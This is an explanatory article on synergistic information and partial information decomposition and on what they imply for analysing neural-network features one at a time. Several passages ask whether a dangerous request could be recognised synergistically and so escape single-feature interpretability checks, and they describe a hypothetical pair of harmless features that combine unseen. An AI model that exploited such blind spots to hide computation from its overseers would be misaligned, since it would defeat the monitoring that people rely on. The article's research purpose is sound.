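# Synergistic Information and the Limits of Feature-by-Feature Interpretability

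## What is synergistic information, and what does analysing features one at a time assume?

Synergistic information about something is available from several variables together but not from any one of them alone. The concept belongs to information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, and neuroscientists use it to study how groups of neurons represent a stimulus. It also matters to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Much of that work examines one part at a time. A researcher picks a component, describes what makes it active, tests its effect on the output and moves on to the next. If a network carries something important synergistically, such as the fact that a request is dangerous, a researcher could inspect every part this way and still miss it.

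### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If a variable $X$ takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Because the logarithm is base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) suggests thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the variable's value.

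Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once we know $X$. Suppose two fair coins are linked so that they land the same way 80% of the time. Seeing one leaves a little over 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information is a little under 0.3 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. To measure what two variables together reveal about a third, we treat the pair as a single variable with one state for each combination of values.

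### Two coin flips and their XOR

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the results of two independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. Let $Y$ be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they agree. The flips are called the sources (the variables that carry information), and $Y$ is called the target (the variable the information is about).

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Probability |
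|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

$Y$ equals 1 in half of the cases, so $H(Y) = 1$ bit. If someone learns only that $X_1 = 0$, two equally likely rows of the table remain, one with $Y = 0$ and one with $Y = 1$. Learning that $X_1 = 1$ leaves the same even odds. Either way, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so $I(X_1;Y) = 1 - 1 = 0$. The same argument gives $I(X_2;Y) = 0$, so neither flip alone helps predict $Y$. Learning both flips identifies the row and therefore $Y$, so $I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

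In a contrasting case, both sources are copies of the target. $Y$ is the result of a fair coin flip, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ both record it. Each source gives 1 bit about $Y$, but the two together still give only 1 bit because the second copy adds nothing. Adding up the separate contributions therefore gives 2 bits, twice the true total. For XOR, the same sum gives 0 bits, although the true total is 1 bit. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with letters. An encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it are useful only together, while two letters with the same plain message duplicate each other.

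### Four atoms and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, turned this contrast into a general scheme, the partial information decomposition (PID). It splits the information that a set of sources carries about a target into parts called atoms. With two sources there are four:

- redundant information $R$, which each source carries by itself;
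- unique information $U_1$, which only $X_1$ carries;
- unique information $U_2$, which only $X_2$ carries;
- synergistic information, or synergy, $S$, which is available only from the two sources taken together.

Three equations tie the atoms to mutual information:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

Synergy is absent from the last two because, by definition, neither source supplies it alone.

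These equations determine the atoms in the coin examples, provided that no atom can be negative. In the XOR case, both single-source terms are zero, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must be zero and $S = 1$. With two copies, the only solution is $R = 1$ with the other atoms zero. Outside extreme cases like these, the three equations generally don't determine the four unknowns.

An example from Williams and Beer makes the gap visible. The target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The first source reveals only whether the target is 2, and the second reveals only whether it is 1. Each source alone gives about 0.918 bits, and together they identify the target, which is worth $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. Every row below satisfies all three equations:

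| Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |

Everything in between does too. Even with every probability known exactly, the same system could contain no synergy or two thirds of a bit. Williams and Beer's own definition of redundancy gives the middle row.

What the equations do fix is a difference. Subtracting the two single-source equations from the first gives

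$$S - R = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y),$$

so a researcher can always tell whether synergy outweighs redundancy, and by how much. Before the PID many people took a positive balance to mean that a system was synergistic and a negative one that it was redundant. As Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018), in *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*, point out, the decomposition allows both to be present at once, and a balance near zero may hide large amounts of each. They also explain why classical information theory cannot break the tie: its other measures of how two sources inform a target, such as the information one source adds once the other is known, follow from the same three quantities and bring no fourth equation.

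The decomposition requires an additional definition, usually a redundancy function, which is a rule for computing $R$. Once $R$ has a value, the other three atoms follow by subtraction. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010, with no consensus on which is best, so any figure for synergy depends partly on the definition used.

### What there is to decompose in a transformer

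Most current large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and a final step converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

A typical layer has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at one word can include information from an earlier word. The MLP then processes each position separately, and the elements of its hidden layer are what people usually mean by a language model's neurons. The residual stream, the running vector at each position, connects these components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the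 outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from that sum and adds its output back in. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together too.

Any of these components can serve as a unit, which is whatever an analysis treats as one variable. To apply a PID, a researcher runs the model on many texts and records the activity of the sources, such as two heads. The researcher also chooses a target, such as the next token, and estimates how the sources and target vary together.

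Neurons and attention heads are often poor units for explaining a network, even though they are the obvious choice. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This can work if only a few properties are present at a time.

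A feature is a direction or learned coordinate that researchers take to represent one property. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that the word means a true property of the input data in some work and an entry in a learned dictionary in other work.

The most common way to obtain such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large set. In symbols, an activation vector $x$ becomes

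$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. The sum is only approximate, and the missing part can matter. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with a dictionary of 16 million features, in which replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction degraded it to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

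Four other tools recur throughout the field:

- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. It shows that the information is present, and leaves open whether the network uses it.
- Ablation removes a unit's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes in the output.
- Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run. If inserting an activation from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation matters for the choice of country.
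- Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour.

"Synergy" is also used more loosely in this literature. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) find it applied to interaction effects between attention heads, to circuits that span several layers and to superposition, which are all different things. A representation can cover many units and still be redundant. If a hundred neurons all become active whenever the text is in French, any one of them is enough to identify the language. An interaction between units means that changing them together has a different effect from the sum of changing each separately, so it is defined by interventions. Synergy in the PID sense concerns what an observer could infer from the units' values, which can be measured without intervening.

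### The working assumption

According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field aims to "decompose a neural network and study its parts in isolation". Work on SAE features does this literally. *SAGE* (2025) defines explaining a feature as finding a description in ordinary language of the input patterns that activate it. The task is then repeated for each of the other features, about 16,000 in a typical example.

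*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the standard automated procedure, which treats each feature separately at every stage. A program collects text samples covering the range of the feature's activity, and a language model writes a description of perhaps 10 to 20 tokens. The model then predicts, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in new text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

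Feature-by-feature analysis therefore assumes that each feature has a meaning that can be stated without reference to other features, that its effect on the model can be measured by changing it alone, and that the separate labels and effects, added together, explain the whole model.

The architecture seems to justify adding up the effects of individual features, because the residual stream and the SAE's reconstruction are both sums. This works for very simple models. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLPs breaks down into a sum of paths from input to output, each of which can be studied independently. But their analysis covers models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they call the omission of MLPs a major weakness. In a full-sized model, later layers apply nonlinear operations to the sum. Suppose a later layer in effect multiplies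 the strengths of two features, both currently at 1. Removing either feature lowers the product from 1 to 0, and so does removing both, whereas adding the separate effects would predict a drop of 2. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that a linear decoder does not determine whether effects on behaviour add, since later computation can make features reinforce or suppress one another. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

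The assumption is attractive mainly because it makes large dictionaries manageable. *DECODE* (2026) gives the typical size of an SAE as 16,384 to 262,144 features. The work of labelling them one at a time grows only in proportion to their number and is easy to divide among many machines. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) notes that researchers have already extended it to millions of features. By contrast, the smaller dictionary contains about 134 million pairs of features and the larger about 34 billion, and triples would add many more. Single labels are also useful on their own. If a feature responds to mentions of food safety and predicts low restaurant ratings, it gives a researcher a hypothesis to test, even if no one understands the rest of the model.

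Few practitioners hold to the assumption strictly. Much of the field's best-known work concerns circuits, which Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, defines as subgraphs of a network that implement specific functions. Describing a circuit therefore means describing how components work together. Even an ordinary probe usually takes in a whole activation vector at once. *DECODE* is about failures of the labelling procedure itself, including feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several features. Each of these features looks coherent in isolation, so checking them one at a time misses the split. *PolySAE* (2026) changes the dictionary. It keeps the linear step that reads features off the activations, for the sake of interpretability, but adds terms to the reconstruction that depend on products of features, so a combination of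 features can contribute something that its members do not contribute separately.

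## When does synergy hide a computation from single-feature analysis?

In a table of design principles, Riedl and Rosas describe synergistic information as not "locally attributable" and add that "modular interpretability fails". Written out in full, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Capable networks integrate information, so their outputs depend on combinations of inputs.
2. Integration shows up as synergy between units.
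3. No single unit carries synergistic information.
4. Safety-relevant computation, such as recognising a dangerous request, is of this kind.

If all four hold, a researcher who studies features one at a time will miss the computations that matter most for safety.

A capable network probably cannot avoid integrating information. For example, whether "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" is true depends on both the place names and the word "not". This dependence is an XOR, because a statement of this form is true if the city is in the country or the sentence contains "not", but not both.

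Whether integration appears as synergy depends on where in the network the researcher looks. Suppose one layer has a unit for whether the city is in the country and another unit for the word "not", and the next layer has a unit that is active when the statement is true. In the earlier layer, only the two units together carry information about truth, so all of that information is synergistic, but in the next layer a single unit carries all of it. A network can therefore integrate information constantly and still leave each result in a single unit, where single-unit analysis would find it. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) reports synergy between attention heads in the middle layers of trained language models. This supports the second premise, but it leaves open whether the results of integration stay spread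 across several components.

### Synergy without interaction, and interaction without synergy

People often take synergy as a sign that the parts of a system combine in some complicated, non-additive way. Plain addition is enough to produce it. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where the sources are two independent fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. $Y$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so $H(Y) = 1.5$ bits. Once we know $X_1$, two equally likely totals remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each flip therefore gives 0.5 bits about the total, and the two together give all 1.5:

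$$S - R = 1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

If redundancy can't be negative, at least half a bit is synergy, whichever redundancy function we choose.

The mechanism is purely additive. Raising $X_1$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ by 1 whatever $X_2$ is, so the sources don't interact. A researcher could measure the two effects separately, add them, and predict every outcome correctly. The synergy comes from uncertainty about $Y$, because an observer who sees only $X_1 = 1$ must also learn $X_2$ to know whether $Y$ is 1 or 2.

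Riedl and Rosas give a less artificial example. They reanalyse a study of people who answered questions with the help of an AI system, and conclude that the pair's success was synergistic. Yet an additive model described the results well, and letting particular users do better or worse than expected on harder questions did not improve its predictions.

Units can also interact strongly under ablation when their synergy is zero. Suppose two units always have the same value, on half the time and off half the time, and a later layer outputs 1 if either is on. Each unit alone provides the full bit of information about the output, so the information is entirely redundant and the synergy is zero. When both units are on, ablating either one leaves the output at 1, but ablating both drops it to 0. The interaction is strong because the separate effects add up to 0 while the joint effect is 1.

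Measuring synergy isn't enough to determine whether causal effects add up, or vice versa. Riedl and Rosas make the same point in their practical guidelines, warning that synergy in recorded data differs from synergy under intervention, and that high-order behaviour differs from a high-order mechanism. For claims about mechanism, they recommend ablations, or fitting models with interactions of increasing order and comparing their fit.

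### What a test of one unit can still find

By definition, no single unit carries synergistic information, in the sense that an observer cannot infer it from one unit's value. Intervening on a single unit can still show that the unit affects the output. Suppose a network computes its output as the XOR of two units. In recorded data, neither unit alone helps predict the output, but flipping either one always flips the output. Half of these changes are increases and half are decreases, so the average change is zero even though the average size of the change is as large as possible.

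A researcher who averaged signed effects would conclude that neither unit mattered. Recording the size of the effects would show that both were essential, but finding the rule requires varying the two units together.

XOR is also an extreme case. With an AND gate, the output is 1 only if both flips are 1. The output has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and each flip alone provides 0.311 bits of information about it, so a study of single units would at least identify the right ones. Riedl and Rosas work through this example with a measure that defines synergy as the most information a message could carry about the target while carrying none about either source alone. The best such message is whether the two flips agree. The output is certainly 0 if they differ and equally likely to be 0 or 1 if they agree, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. The synergy by this measure is therefore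 $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits.

### Synergy depends on the basis

Synergy between one set of units can vanish when we describe the same activations with another set. Let $Y$ be the signal a researcher is looking for, and let $N$ be unrelated noise. One unit mixes the two, and another records the noise almost perfectly:

$$X_1 = Y + N, \qquad X_2 = N + \varepsilon.$$

$Y$, $N$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussian variables with variances 1, 1 and 0.01. For a Gaussian signal with independent Gaussian noise added, the mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{signal variance}/\text{noise variance})$, which gives:

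| Observed | Information about $Y$ (bits) |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.50 |
| $X_2$ | 0 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 3.34 |
| $X_1 - X_2$ | 3.33 |

Because $X_2$ alone carries no information about $Y$, any decomposition without negative atoms must set redundancy to zero and synergy to about 2.8 bits. Someone labelling units one at a time would dismiss $X_2$ as irrelevant to $Y$, although it is needed to recover $Y$. The difference $X_1 - X_2 = Y - \varepsilon$ recovers nearly all the information about $Y$, and because it is a single direction in activation space, an ordinary linear probe would find it. If we treat $X_1 - X_2$ and $X_2$ as the two units, we lose no information and the synergy falls to less than 0.01 bits, even though the network is unchanged.

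An SAE is meant to make this kind of change. Its encoder computes each feature's strength from a weighted sum over all the neurons, so one feature can do the subtraction. Synergy between neurons or attention heads is therefore not a reason to reject analyzing an SAE feature by feature. The relevant synergy is whatever remains between the SAE's features, and it has to be measured separately.

XOR behaves differently. Plot the four combinations of two bits as the corners of a square, and the two cases with XOR equal to 1 sit at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the other two, so the best linear probe gets three corners out of four, or 75%. (The sum $X_1 + X_2$ does determine the XOR, but the value that means "different" lies between the two that mean "same", and a single threshold can't isolate it.) The obstacle disappears if there is also a unit for the product of the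 bits, because

$$X_1 \oplus X_2 = X_1 + X_2 - 2X_1X_2,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. With the product available, a weighted sum reads the XOR exactly. Networks can produce such terms easily. As Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out, one neuron that computes $\max(0, X_1 + X_2 - 1)$ is active only when both bits are 1. An SAE feature has a similar form, so a dictionary could contain a feature for "both", but none of its features could be the XOR of two bits unless an earlier layer had already computed part of it.

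### It also depends on the target

Researchers ran into this problem with OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. Its creators could read the colour of each disc from the model's activations with non-linear probes but not with linear ones, and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead probed for whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's.

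Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty levelled off at about 75% accuracy, while non-linear probes reached almost 99%. Linear probes exceeded 99% when the labels were mine, yours or empty. A disc's colour is an XOR-like combination of whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is. Someone probing for colour would therefore find no direction that predicts it well, even though each square has a single direction for ownership.

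Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions by editing the activations to change a disc's owner and comparing the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.7 errors on average. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from an earlier, more complicated editing method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all developed representations of the board.

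*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) concludes from this and similar cases that a claim that a feature is linearly represented is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. A claim of synergy also requires all of these, plus a stated set of units.

Their survey also lists representations that are not single directions, such as a circle for the months of the year. These need not be highly synergistic. If twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle with one on each axis, either coordinate alone narrows the month down to one or two. Each coordinate gives 2.75 of the 3.58 bits needed to identify the month, so redundancy exceeds synergy by about 1.9 bits.

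### Spread-out representations

Superposition is another thing that people confuse with synergy. Hänni and colleagues give an exact condition for being able to read each of the overlapping features. A feature $f$, which is 0 or 1, has a linear representation with error $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed direction $r$ such that

$$|r \cdot a(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$, where $a(x)$ is the activation vector. The direction may involve every neuron and overlap with thousands of others, but it is still one direction per feature. The overlap can create synergy between neurons in the same way as the noise in the earlier example, where $X_1$ responded to two unrelated things. Once a researcher has the right directions, that synergy is gone.

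A computation can also be spread across many neurons. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network with 1,000 neurons and 100 on/off inputs, three of which were on at a time, to output the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs. Every neuron contributed to every output, rather than specialising in a few pairs. Each neuron gave every input either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, in no discernible pattern.

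For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights on those inputs: both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order. Adding the activity of the groups with matching signs and subtracting the activity of the mixed groups gives the AND of the two inputs. Averaging over many neurons in each group reduces the noise from other inputs. Training produced this spread-out solution even when there was a neuron available for every pair.

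Labelling these neurons one at a time would not explain how the network works, and neither would looking for a small circuit behind each output. But each AND still has its own direction, which a linear probe can read. Newgas's network is therefore a strong argument against treating neurons as the units of analysis, but a much weaker one against using features. It is a toy model with clean inputs and a task chosen for its simplicity, and Newgas does not expect such a tidy pattern of weights in real models.

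### XORs that language models represent as directions

If nonlinear layers turn combinations into directions, how many combinations do real language models represent this way? Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that when a linear probe can read two features from a language model, a linear probe can often read their XOR too, even where the model has no obvious use for the XOR. Marks (2024) set out to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*

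Marks took statements about where cities are, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Marks then tested whether a probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could tell if a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. There is no natural reason to compute this. The probe was nearly perfect on statements it had not seen, and Marks conceded the point. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% that comes from detecting whether a statement has "Alice", "not" or both.

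A linearly represented XOR can make a probe generalize badly. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature $a$ on data where feature $b$ is always absent. On that data, $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical. If their directions were equally prominent, the probe would mix them equally and fall to chance once $b$ was present. Real probes often do better. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although one trained on statements without "not" transferred badly to statements with it. Differences in prominence seem to be part of the explanation. "Alice" and "not" lay along the third and first principal components of the activations (the directions of greatest variation), respectively, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

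Commenters on the post narrowed the claim. One paired "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model, and found that probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on their XOR. Another found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Marks's main dataset was also small, with 3,000 statements for a model with 5,120 dimensions, and its split into training and test sets pushed some scores on the shuffled model below chance. The below-chance scores disappeared when Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs.

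Hänni and colleagues later proved that when only a few inputs are on at a time, a single wide layer with random weights contains a readable direction for the AND of every pair of inputs. XORs follow by the formula above. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain Marks's result. They conclude from it that a probe may find a concept the network never uses, and that many SAE features may also represent unused concepts.

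Newgas also suggests that probes still generalise because, in the small AND network, reading an XOR takes much larger weights than reading a basic feature, and the usual training penalty on large weights makes a probe more likely to learn the basic feature. Neither account fully fits Marks's shuffled model, in which the XOR was not readable. In a commenter's experiment with random networks, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Whether language models represent XORs by accident or because some of them are useful is unsettled.

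A combination that is purely synergistic in one layer can be a direction a few layers later, so a researcher who already suspects it can train a probe for it. But reading through a dictionary of SAE features may never reveal it, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a direction that accounts for little of the variation improves reconstruction only slightly.

### The case for measuring it anyway

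Riedl and Rosas accept that the measurements depend on such choices but still think information decomposition is the right foundation. They count a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They argue that without such a criterion, claims that a model is "more than the sum of its parts" can't be compared or refuted. Simpler measures such as mutual information mix synergy with redundancy, and methods that map which parts interact don't identify the type of information the interaction carries.

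They describe three tests. One looks for synergy in what pairs of parts reveal about their joint future, and another asks whether a summary of the whole system predicts its future in a way that its parts do not. The most practical test is a subtraction. If $V$ is the summary now, $V'$ is the same summary a fixed number of steps later, and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the parts now, then

$$\Psi = I(V;V') - \big[\,I(X_1;V') + \dots + I(X_n;V')\,\big]$$

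is the amount by which the summary predicts its own future beyond what the parts predict separately. A positive value suggests synergy. A negative one is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information again for every part that carries it.

Synergy is a reasonable necessary condition for emergence. In their worked examples, however, Riedl and Rosas treat any positive amount as sufficient, and by that standard two coin flips and their total would count as emergent. The criterion is more convincing when combined with their five-rung ladder of evidence: detecting synergy, localising it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and using it to make predictions. Finding synergy between attention heads is on the bottom rung. To show that a researcher would miss something important by analysing features one at a time, one must at least identify the synergy's causal role in a particular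 behaviour.

They also state that the parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure are "not given by the theory", and recommend justifying each choice and repeating the analysis with at least one alternative. This guards against results that hold for only one arbitrary choice, but it can't show that any of the choices match the variables the network computes with. In OthelloGPT, for example, black and white were a sensible choice, but the network encodes each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

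They also conjecture that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, it breaks a highly synergistic problem into steps and stores the intermediate results as text. The internal activations of reasoning models should then show less synergy on each pass than those of ordinary models. Nobody has yet confirmed this. If it is right, some of the integration that is hard to find in the activations would be readable in the model's written reasoning.

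None of this is direct evidence for the premise about safety. Synergy between heads doesn't show that recognising a dangerous request is synergistic, and some evidence suggests that it isn't. Studies in the survey by Lee and colleagues report single directions for truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, deception and harmful behaviour. But Lee and colleagues stress that a linear representation of one feature in one model implies nothing about other features or other models. Even when researchers can read a feature from a direction, the network may not use that direction.

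The argument succeeds in fewer cases than its premises suggest. One such case would involve two SAE features that are both common in harmless requests, such as one for a particular chemical and one for enclosed spaces. Later layers would respond to the two together in a way they don't respond to either alone, and no third feature in the dictionary would represent the combination. Both features' labels would be accurate without indicating any danger.

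## How do the competing measures split the same information?

Even in some simple cases, the choice of redundancy function can move the synergy between two sources from zero to a full bit.

Most definitions fit the framework of Williams and Beer, who require three things of a redundancy function. The order of the sources must not matter, the redundancy of a single source must equal its mutual information with the target, and adding a source must never increase redundancy (monotonicity). Together, these rules mean that the redundancy of two sources is at least zero and at most the smaller of their mutual informations with the target.

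With three or more sources, groups of sources can also share information. For example, one atom is the information available either from $X_1$ or from $X_2$ and $X_3$ together. Williams and Beer arrange all such combinations in a lattice, an ordering in which the redundancy at each point includes everything below it. Subtracting the atoms below a point from its redundancy leaves that point's own atom. The number of atoms grows very quickly with the number of sources, so the examples here use two.

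### Comparing amounts of information

Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, $I_{\min}$, looks at each value of the target separately. For a value $y$, the specific information from source $X_i$ is the average amount by which seeing the source makes $y$ less surprising:

$$I(Y{=}y;X_i) = \sum_{x} p(x|y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}.$$

Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' contributions, averaged over the target's values:

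$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i).$$

In the earlier example, the target $Y$ has three equally likely values, $X_1$ reveals only whether $Y = 2$, and $X_2$ reveals only whether $Y = 1$. When $Y = 0$, each source rules out one alternative, which provides $\log_2 1.5 = 0.585$ bits. When $Y = 1$, $X_2$ identifies the value (1.585 bits) and $X_1$ rules out one alternative (0.585 bits), so the minimum is 0.585 bits. When $Y = 2$, the sources swap roles. The minimum is the same in all three cases, so redundancy is 0.585 bits.

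The weakness of $I_{\min}$ is that it compares how much information the sources provide, not whether they provide the same information. The standard counterexample is the two-bit copy, where the sources are two independent fair coin flips and the target is the pair $(X_1, X_2)$. Each source makes any given pair one bit less surprising, so $I_{\min}$ is 1 bit, even though the sources reveal different halves of the pair.

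Minimum mutual information (MMI) is simpler still. It takes the minimum after averaging:

$$R_{\text{MMI}} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

This is the largest redundancy that Williams and Beer's rules allow. Because the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, it also gives the largest synergy. Substituting it into the two-source equations gives

$$S_{\text{MMI}} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \max\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\},$$

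so synergy is whatever the weaker source adds once we know the stronger one. The weaker source never has any unique information. In the two-bit copy, MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as $I_{\min}$ does.

MMI is popular because it needs only three mutual informations, but there is a stronger reason to use it for Gaussian variables. Liardi and colleagues note that with two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target, MMI, $I_{\min}$ and several other measures all give the same decomposition. In this case, the weaker source is statistically equivalent to a noisier version of the stronger one, so it has no unique information about the target. This argument doesn't extend to targets made of several variables. Riedl and Rosas warn that MMI may be inappropriate for non-Gaussian variables, although it is still an upper bound on redundancy.

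### Comparing what the sources are useful for

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts from unique information instead. Suppose Alice sees $X_1$, Bob sees $X_2$, and each must choose an action whose reward depends on $Y$. $X_1$ has unique information about $Y$ if Alice can expect a higher reward than Bob in some decision problem.

Whether such a problem exists depends only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that unique and redundant information depend only on the two pair distributions, $(X_1,Y)$ and $(X_2,Y)$. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all joint distributions $Q$ that have the same two pair distributions as the real system. Their measure, known as BROJA after the authors' initials, is

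$$S_{\text{BROJA}} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \min_{Q \in \Delta} I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

To measure synergy, we keep each source's joint distribution with the target fixed and find the joint distribution of all three variables that minimizes the two sources' combined information about the target. Synergy is the difference between their actual combined information and this minimum. Griffith and Koch independently arrived at an equivalent measure.

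For the AND gate, each source has the same joint distribution with the output. One allowed rearrangement makes the two sources always equal. In it, both sources and the output are 0 half the time, both sources are 1 and the output is 0 a quarter of the time, and all three are 1 the remaining quarter. The second source then adds nothing to the first, so the pair gives only the 0.311 bits that each gives alone. The original pair gives 0.811 bits, so synergy is $0.811 - 0.311 = 0.5$ bits. Redundancy is 0.311 bits, and neither source has unique information.

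For the two-bit copy, no rearrangement is possible because the target contains both sources, which fixes how they occur together. Synergy is therefore zero, and each source has 1 bit of unique information.

Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that no other continuous measure with non-negative atoms that shares their assumption gives less redundancy or less synergy than BROJA. It is the only such measure under which synergy can never be proved from the two pair distributions alone.

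Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, disputes this assumption, objecting that the optimisation can create correlation between the sources and then count it as redundancy. In an AND gate, for example, the real inputs are independent, but the distribution used to measure their redundancy makes them identical. Ince also rejects the idea that sources with the same relation to the target cannot have unique information. When the inputs to an AND gate are 0 and 1, someone who sees only the 0 knows the output, while someone who sees only the 1 doesn't. The two inputs are equally informative only on average. BROJA also has a practical limit, since it gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

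### Working case by case

Pointwise measures calculate redundancy for each combination of values and average at the end. The surprisal of an outcome $y$ is $\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$, so the more unlikely the outcome, the higher its surprisal. Seeing $x_i$ lowers the surprisal of $y$ by

$$\Delta_i = \log_2 \frac{p(y|x_i)}{p(y)},$$

which is negative if $x_i$ made the actual outcome look less likely. Let $\Delta_{12}$ be the same quantity for both sources together. The overlap between the sources is then $c = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 - \Delta_{12}$.

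Ince argues that $c$ represents something shared only when $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_{12}$ and $c$ itself all have the same sign. The measure, called common change in surprisal (CCS), counts the overlap in those cases and sets it to zero in the rest:

$$R_{\text{CCS}} = \sum_{\text{same sign}} \tilde p(x_1,x_2,y)\; c(x_1,x_2,y).$$

With two sources, $\tilde p$ is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the real system on every pair of variables. For the AND gate, $\tilde p$ is the same as the real distribution. For XOR, where every pair of variables is independent, $\tilde p$ is uniform over all eight combinations of values, and the redundancy is zero.

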